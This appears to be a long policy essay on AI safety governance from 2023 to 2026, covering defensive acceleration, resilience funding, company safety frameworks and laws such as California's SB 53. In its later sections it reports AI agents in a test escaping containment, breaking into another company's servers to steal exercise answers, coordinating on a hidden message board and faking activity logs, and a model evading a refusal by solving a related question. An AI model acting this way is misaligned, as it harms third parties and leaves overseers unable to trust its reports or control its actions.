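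Federal efforts to override state AI laws had stalled too, so states could still legislate. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and in September Congress was still working on drafts that combined national rules with limits on state rules. Officials had also begun checking some unreleased models in private, on terms they haven't published.

### Defensive acceleration

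Buterin first described defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in November 2023, ten months before the veto. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to favour ones that work without a powerful central authority. The name plays on "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, whose followers want to speed up technology in general.

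Buterin connects defence with decentralisation because, when attacking is easy, people who can't protect themselves turn to a strong protector, who may never give the power back. Where defence is easy, small communities can look after themselves, as in his example of Switzerland. He thinks spreading technology widely without favouring defence leaves everyone exposed to the next attack, while having a central authority protect everyone makes that authority a danger. He also thinks slowing technology down gives up large benefits and rewards whoever secretly carries on.

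He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease disappears within two months. As an invented example of how this could work, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filtering halves that to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If 60 per cent of people take these precautions, and those people pass on the virus 60 per cent less often, transmission falls by 36 per cent, which by itself leaves 1.92. Together, the two measures bring the figure down to 0.96, and the outbreak dies out because each case leads to fewer than one new case.

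Masks and filters don't have to be perfect, and masks don't have to be mandatory. But someone has to pay for the filters, and many landlords wouldn't install them unless a building code required it.

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics thought fifty years might be enough time to build these defences, but they expected AI as capable as people within about three years and superintelligence, far beyond any human, within another three. They argued that on that timetable governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

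Buterin accepts that this might be true. Among possible rules, he prefers legal liability because it doesn't depend on details such as training costs. Most of the liability would fall on the people who use an AI system and the companies that supply it. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The clinic that ignored a security fix could then owe money to strangers harmed by an attack from its computers, which would give it a much better reason to install the fix.

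If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, which he thinks would buy time to prepare. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years. Buterin, the best-known advocate of building defences, is therefore open to binding rules, including one far more drastic than anything in SB 1047.

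### Dynamism, stasis and resilience

In arguing for a change of approach, Toner borrows from *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 book by the journalist Virginia Postrel. Postrel contrasts "dynamists", who value experiment and competition and expect people to learn from mistakes, with "stasists", who want stability and control, usually through detailed rules for everyone. Toner rejects the common charge that AI safety advocates dislike technology, but she thinks several of their favourite ideas were stasist, including licensing, the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and the hope of keeping dangerous capabilities in a few hands. She particularly dislikes a paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a civilisation might need constant worldwide surveillance to survive certain inventions.

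Toner acknowledges the objection that dynamism is no use to people who are dead. She agrees that the worst risks need handling, but says that handling them by concentrating power in a few people would also be a failure. She doesn't claim to have a solution. The policies she finds promising are transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits, open models and defensive technology.

Toner's list includes both laws and tools. Whistleblowers need legal protection, and SB 1047 would have required audits and published protocols. A dynamist could have supported much of SB 1047 while opposing a licence. Her distinction helps in choosing between kinds of rules, but it isn't a reason to stop asking for rules.

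Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who started a nonprofit in November 2026, make the newest version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Arvind Narayanan had sat in on the Do Not Track talks. The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to depend on alignment (training models to do what people intend) or on keeping models away from the wrong people. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience "the most neglected component today".

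*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses phishing as an example. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the user wants to sell something or steal passwords. An email filter can check the link and the sender's address, so it is a better place to stop the fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues also think AI will transform society at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by how quickly AI improves. That would leave time to build defences, but the hospitals and water companies that have to install them are also slow to change, while a criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are already adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

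### What people are building, and who pays

Much of the money for resilience comes from OpenAI and the foundation that partly owns it. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion, which covers research on curing diseases as well as resilience, and it hasn't said how it will divide the money. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) wrongly assigns the whole sum to resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) expected the foundation to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. By mid-2026 it was finalising a little over $130 million in resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. That is about half of one per cent of the $25 billion.

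| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | First resilience grants, covering biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million | SecureBio's early-warning system for outbreaks |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Cheaper access to its own cybersecurity models, with training and support |
| Anthropic | $4 million | Open-source security groups |
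| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | Research on whether biology tests of AI predict real laboratory ability |

These amounts may overlap and don't measure the same thing. The $1 billion in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* includes discounts on products whose prices OpenAI sets, and the offer will probably win the company customers as well as help hospitals and utilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the offer with criticism of OpenAI after one of its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The amounts are also hard to add up because people use "resilience" differently. Woollaston heard from more than 50 experts who couldn't agree on a meaning, and some used it for restoring files from a backup.

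In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio looks for new diseases in wastewater and nasal swabs. An ordinary test looks for one known virus, but SecureBio uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the DNA and RNA of everything in the sample, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. The team can watch for sequences that become steadily more common, or for a piece of a known virus joined to something that doesn't belong there. This could reveal an engineered virus before doctors recognised a new illness. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving vetted developers of vaccines and diagnostics access to the company's biology model.

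Evaluation tools are meant to show what a model can do before it causes harm. Many biology evaluations are written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a project to check whether the scores match real laboratory ability. Future laws could use the results, because rules based on test scores depend on the tests being accurate.

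Other researchers are working on ways to verify a future agreement between countries. Buterin mentions checking the location of AI chips, which can be done by timing their replies to a trusted server. The server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The physicist Michael Nielsen mentions a technique for nuclear inspections that lets an inspector confirm a claim about a warhead without learning its design. Something similar might have eased the old dispute over trade secrets in the talks on biological weapons, although it wouldn't have revealed anyone's intentions.

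Buterin has also worked on ways to fund public goods, which everybody needs but nobody sells. One method, quadratic funding, adds money from a common pool to small donations. For each project, it takes the square root of every donation, adds up the results and squares the total. A project with a hundred $1 donations can receive up to $10,000, while a project with a single $100 donation receives only $100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin admits that it turns into a popularity contest, and few people campaign for software like the file-compression library xz.

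His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a particular program. AI models compete to predict the rest of the answers, and the organisers choose the mix that best fits what the jurors said. This could direct money to the neglected maintainers whom the European software law does little to pay, though somebody still has to put money into the pool.

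### Campaigners and builders

Many advocates responded to the stall by campaigning harder. ControlAI, a campaign group, says it has briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and that 112 back its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. But supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than passing a bill. In 1999, a majority of House members co-sponsored the SAFE Act, which put pressure on the White House but did not become law.

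At least one group went from building to campaigning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, spent about two decades on technical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence. Eric Hughes reasoned similarly when the Clipper chip drew him into politics.

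Most of the people building defences came from outside AI policy. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, co-founded OpenAI and left its research on advanced models in March 2026, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*. Buterin came from cryptocurrency. Matt Clifford, who helped to lead the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, comes closer to having moved from policy to building. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported in 2024 that Entrepreneur First, the start-up incubator he co-founded, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay. But Clifford was an investor before he worked on the summit, and the programme began before the veto of SB 1047.

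Funding has shifted, and ideas probably have too. Toner noticed in 2025 that AI safety advocates were becoming warier of centralised power. There is much less sign that disappointed campaigners left policy to build tools. The timing doesn't fit that explanation either, since d/acc came before the veto and the foundation's money came from OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025.

### Whether defence can keep up

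*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) raises careful doubts about defence. Nielsen worked on neural networks until 2015, when he stopped because he feared the long-term effects. He argues that deeper knowledge of nature brings benefits and dangers together. For example, learning how to make a virus evade the immune system can help with both gene therapy and weapons. If superintelligence speeds up science, it will also speed up the discovery of threats. Defences often need a whole society to cooperate, so they arrive only as fast as institutions can act.

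Nielsen has little faith in safeguards inside the models. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. But they published the model, so anyone with the right data could train it further and put the knowledge back. In an experiment with a language model, a team that included Kevin Esvelt of MIT found that removing this kind of protection cost a few hundred dollars. Nielsen concludes that society has to make the world outside the model safe.

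He draws a comparison with fire. People protect houses with fireproof materials, alarms and fire engines, rather than by trying to design matches that can't burn a house down. They have understood the danger of fire for centuries, yet in 2014 Americans were still spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, over twelve times the OpenAI Foundation's entire $25 billion commitment.

Zaremba also uses fire as a precedent, along with electricity, and is much more hopeful. He credits the safety of electricity partly to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests equipment, and to the National Electrical Code. Private bodies wrote the code in 1897, and states and cities later made it law. Building codes are also law. His examples are therefore cases of safety rules becoming law, and they give little support to the idea that resilience can replace regulation.

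Supporters of defence have some answers to the problem of speed. AI also helps defenders, as it did Mozilla, though smaller projects have struggled to keep up. Cost may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Nielsen, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, observes that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco. If engineered diseases became common, rich countries could probably afford much safer buildings. Buterin's pause would also give slow institutions another year or two.

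Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls a cheap and simple method of causing catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He thinks people will probably find one if science carries on under present institutions, and that some might defeat every defence. The only protection against those is to stop anybody from discovering them. Toner agrees that such a recipe would probably destroy us, but she thinks many dangerous inventions are less extreme and that the damage they do depends on the society they appear in. She objects that measures designed for the worst case, such as constant surveillance, would do great harm if the worst case never came.

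The two disagree mainly about how many threats defence can stop, which is hard to settle because nobody can count inventions that don't exist yet. Nielsen also dislikes surveillance run by authorities that people have to trust. He hopes cryptography can limit what those running it learn, as it does in SecureDNA's screening.

### The most reckless developer

Tools don't bind anyone who chooses not to use them. A company that skips testing can release its models sooner and win customers while a more careful competitor runs tests and publishes the results. Kohler and Klaus welcome voluntary commitments as a first step, but say that safety "cannot be left entirely to the discretion of private industry".

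Nielsen explains that the market punishes carelessness when the harm is immediate and people know which company caused it. In 2016, users quickly taught Microsoft's new chatbot, Tay, to post racist abuse, and Microsoft's embarrassment gave other companies a strong reason to prevent a repeat. The market works badly when the harm takes years to appear, falls on people who aren't customers, or has no clear author. All three may be true if a model helps someone design a pathogen.

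Defences outside the models partly answer this. Buterin wants protection that doesn't assume "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". An air filter removes a virus whichever company's model helped to design it, and fixing a software flaw protects against every attacker who tries to use it. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to take power. It would have to break into computers, release a disease or manipulate people, he argues, and defenders can prepare for each. These are sensible routes to defend, but an AI much cleverer than the defenders might find another.

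Laws also have gaps. SB 1047 would not have reached every developer in the world, and Buterin expects any government to exempt its own military, which he thinks is the most likely source of a catastrophe. These gaps are good reasons to build defences as well as pass laws, but they don't make voluntary promises harder to break.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Nielsen also criticises some safety work for making AI advance faster. In his view, nearly all technical alignment work also serves the business goals of the companies that do it. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it politer and more useful, so customers pay for it and the revenue funds the next model. He calls this "market-supplied safety". It solves problems that customers notice, but speeds up the discovery of dangers that nobody is paying to prevent.

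Paul Christiano, who helped invent the ratings method, defended it in 2023, arguing that it had probably sped up AI only a little, because companies would have found something like it anyway, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. Nielsen found this thoughtful but unconvincing. Neither can observe how AI would have developed without the method. Christiano's first argument is strong for an idea that several companies were close to, but weaker for a field that has trained hundreds of specialists whom AI companies then hire.

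The criticism applies to some kinds of building much more than others. Wastewater monitoring does not improve chatbots. Subsidised access to OpenAI's security models may protect a water company, but it also creates demand for the models.

Defences could also encourage developers to take more risks. A SecureBio employee who worked on the OpenAI Foundation's grant considered this before SecureBio accepted the money. The effect on developers' own safeguards seemed small, because developers would still fear lawsuits and scandal, and earlier warning of an attack would prevent only part of the damage. The employee worried more that OpenAI could point to the grant as evidence that it was dealing with the danger, and so avoid costlier measures. The foundation has almost the same board as OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, which also gives the foundation a financial reason to dislike any law that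 would lower the company's value.

The grant gave OpenAI no formal control over what SecureBio could publish. In April 2026, while the application was pending, SecureBio's separate evaluation team reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then answered it by solving a closely related one. OpenAI had paid for that evaluation too. The employee still thought the grant was worth taking, and asked people to keep pressuring OpenAI and to campaign for regulation, because no company gains by slowing down alone.

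## What happened to AI safety's voluntary measures when laws arrived, 2023–2026

Before any law required it, AI companies wrote safety frameworks, which are rules for handling their own dangerous models. Legislators have copied these frameworks more closely than any other voluntary measure in AI.

Anthropic published the first framework, a series of conditional promises, in September 2023. The idea came partly from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

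1. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that ability and for signs that they are getting close to it.
3. If a model has the ability, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft.
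4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company waits.

Anthropic modeled its numbered safety levels on those used in laboratories that handle germs. In May 2025 it applied level 3 for the first time, because its tests could no longer rule out that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had published its own safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

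Seven companies also made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies signed that September. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

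In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the following February. They agreed to set limits on tolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't stay within them. By the deadline, the French company Mistral had published no framework, and Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft.

### How well companies kept their promises

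Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using only what each had made public. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that measure, so the other five averaged only a little over 50 per cent.

A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unguarded, since firms have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences, but it does mean that outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI's high score doesn't prove that its safeguards were strong either, because it measures disclosure. Within a year, the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems.

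Companies also rewrote their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and it stopped tracking persuasion as one of its most serious risks. Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in May 2025, shortly before it first had to meet it, so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers, which is a serious argument and also a reason for a rule that binds everybody.

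Some revisions made frameworks stricter. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025. But until 2026 no American law limited how much a company could weaken its framework.

### What the laws kept, dropped and added

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most advanced models. Senator Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

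The California and New York legislatures were unusually open about writing a voluntary practice into law. The findings in California's SB 53 state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived copy). New York's amendments to its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, contain almost the same sentence (New York State Senate, 2026).

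The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, but gives little detail on how. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill in the detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way.

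| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Write, publish and follow one | The same, "in detail" |
| Stopping | Don't develop or deploy if the risk exceeds the company's limits | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | No rule beyond what the company's framework promises | As in California |
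| Outside checks | Consider them "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses them | As in California |
| Reporting incidents | No fixed duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | None | For breaching the Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

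Neither American law includes the promise to stop. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it weighs risk when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't forbid it from releasing one that fails its tests. If the developer's framework includes a promise to stop, the state can enforce it, but the developer can delete the promise as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, although it gave competition as the reason.

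In 2023 companies promised the White House to protect "unreleased model weights". California's SB 53 uses the same phrase and requires large developers to describe how they secure those weights, but it requires them to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The European code requires signatories to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. California therefore asks for little evidence that companies are keeping the promise they had the worst record of demonstrating.

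The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the concessions the bill's backers made to opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and another industry body still opposed the bill, and the state chamber of commerce wanted more changes. Anthropic, unions and AI safety groups supported it. Anthropic already had a framework, so the law would add little burden and would bind its rivals too, much as a screening mandate suited DNA companies that already screened.

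New York also weakened its AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, before finalizing it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version has no such ban. It also omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The fines are lower than the original $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

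Illinois brought back audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law follows the same "core regulatory template" as those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. That requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

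*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating advanced AI through published frameworks, despite federal opposition to state rules. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts take the same approach. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what big companies "already claim to follow" and so levels the playing field. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Voluntary frameworks made such laws easy to write. They probably also influenced the laws' form, since the states required companies to publish and follow their own rules instead of setting safety standards themselves.

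### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and by September critics were questioning both of its main duties, to follow the framework and to report incidents.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, SB 53, at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to comply with SB 53, promising to rate each new model from one to three on four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing the ratings. It assessed the models against its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

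OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. The four risks are the ones the European code tells companies to assess, so OpenAI seems to have written one document for regulators and kept using another for its decisions. SB 53 allows fines for such a mismatch, but only the attorney general can sue. The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI.

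The reporting duty faced a harder test that summer. During an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise, the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, used a software flaw to reach the internet. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the exercise. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board that other agents had set up, and that 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

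At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires a report if stolen weights or loss of control of a model causes death or injury, or if catastrophic harm has already happened. The only other case is when a model, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

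Faking logs looks like deception, and OpenAI designed its exercise to test hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. The remaining question is whether the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's reading of the law is defensible, but it means that hundreds of AI agents can attack another company without their developer having to tell the state. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

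Other AI companies had incidents similar to OpenAI's break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had ignored evidence that their targets were real. Meta also disclosed a similar incident. SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

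An unnamed former OpenAI employee quoted in Mission Local estimated "very roughly" that SB 1047 would have put California's AI policy about two years ahead. That fits the dates for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026 and Illinois will require from January 2028. Whether SB 1047 would have improved reporting is less certain. It would have given companies 72 hours to report a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener believes the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that, much as they could under SB 53.

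It is even harder to judge whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigned for both bills, thinks SB 1047 would have required companies to take extra measures against loss of control. An auditor might have found the weak containment, or might have spent the first year arguing about what counts as good containment.

The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate. Voluntary disclosure therefore produced more information than the law did, but on OpenAI's terms. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

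By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later rules, but they say California needs to get enough information about serious incidents. The law's narrow definition of these incidents has kept it from serving that purpose.

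### European enforcement

European regulators have stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that got out of their tests.

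The European rules also have gaps. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the reporting duty depends on a definition with unclear scope. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a public library of code packages, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute attributes the silence at least partly to this uncertainty. The Next Web also reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes internal tests from the Act. If they are right, the law provides the least coverage at the stage when the 2026 break-ins happened.

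### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI made in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations choose what to publish, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

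These arrangements improve on the August investigation, because an evaluator who is already inside can notice a problem before the company decides to disclose it. But the comparison with banks is generous, because a bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, and the bank can't end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could stop inviting them.

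The evaluators may also make a law more workable. By January 2028, when the Illinois audits start, METR and the others will have had more than a year to develop the best practices that critics of SB 1047's audits said were missing. But trade associations could also cite the evaluators as proof that other states don't need audits.

Few people have the necessary skills, and they move between organizations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports. Another works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's evaluators. This does not discredit the report, but it makes complete independence hard to find.

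### The antitrust suit

Competitors that act together voluntarily can be accused of making an illegal agreement, a problem that a statute avoids. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which now includes xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

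American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. Similar public statements aren't enough to prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need other evidence that the companies made one. If they find it, good intentions may not help the defendants. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, engineers defended their rule against competing on price by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors couldn't justify the restriction by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

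A company can lawfully promise to pause on its own, but it then bears the burden alone, as Anthropic found. A joint promise would spread the burden but might be illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. The DNA suppliers ran less antitrust risk because their joint protocol set conditions on a few suspicious orders and left them free to compete for the rest. A pause in training would restrict the AI companies' main product, so advocates of a slowdown need a law more than advocates of better testing do.

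### How far the older cases apply

In 2024, Vermeer suggested choosing a historical model for governing AI according to the kind of system. If a dangerous system needs huge resources and physical equipment that inspectors can watch, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering are a closer match. Low-risk AI could follow the internet, whose standards engineers wrote largely without government direction. He warned against imitating the controls on encryption.

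By 2026 the most advanced AI fitted two of these descriptions. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that SB 53 can use that amount to define which developers it covers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them like any other file. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best one that companies offered to the public. By the time an annual audit appears, anyone may therefore be able to download a model as capable as the one audited.

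| | Encryption | DNA synthesis | Open-source security | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the voluntary measure | Programmers who wanted less government control | The suppliers | Volunteers, and companies that use their code | The developers, with a few nonprofits |
| How many organisations matter | A few software makers for most users | Five firms had about 80 per cent of sales in 2009 | Thousands of projects | A handful at the front |
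| How the technology spreads | Anyone can copy the code | By post, and increasingly through benchtop machines | Anyone can copy the code | Training is expensive, but published models are free to copy |
| From first voluntary measure to law | PGP in 1991, freer exports in 2000 | Codes in 2009, US policy in 2026 | Joint funding in 2014, EU law in 2024 | Frameworks in 2023, SB 53 in 2025 |

Encryption is the weakest guide to safety frameworks, because encryption tools protected their users whatever anyone else did, while a framework protects people only if the company follows it. Encryption controls are relevant to proposals to restrict open models, since limits on downloadable models would probably also hinder ordinary users more than determined ones. In Vermeer's account, the controls also show the danger of weak compromises. Standards writers left room for the weak "export-grade" keys that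 the rules allowed, and in 2023 researchers found a related weakness in a radio system used by emergency services. Legal wording can last as long as code, and three states have now copied much of the same wording on AI, including definitions that one of them had already weakened.

Every laboratory observed the voluntary pause in gene-splicing experiments before the 1975 Asilomar meeting, but those scientists broadly agreed about the danger, and most had no product that a rival could sell first. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking for a slowdown. But their employers compete for customers, and employees don't decide when to release a model.

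DNA synthesis is the closest match, because the suppliers who would face regulation wrote the voluntary rules themselves and some of them later asked for a law. Two differences make AI harder. A DNA supplier mainly checks strangers, and it loses one order if it turns a customer away. An AI developer is judging its own product, and a bad result could delay the model its revenue depends on. AI also has so few leading developers that a handful of signatures can make a scheme look complete, and in the experiments on pollution, voluntary action reduced support for strict rules most when a scheme looked complete. However, having few developers should also make a law easier to enforce, since a regulator can know every company it has to watch.

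The older cases also moved more slowly. Seventeen years passed between the DNA codes and a binding American policy, and the screening method changed little in that time. SB 53 came two years after the first AI framework, yet OpenAI's releases of June, July and September 2026 all fell between two annual reviews of its framework. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change which models and companies the law covers. It does not have to review the law's definition of a reportable incident, the part that failed in the summer of 2026.
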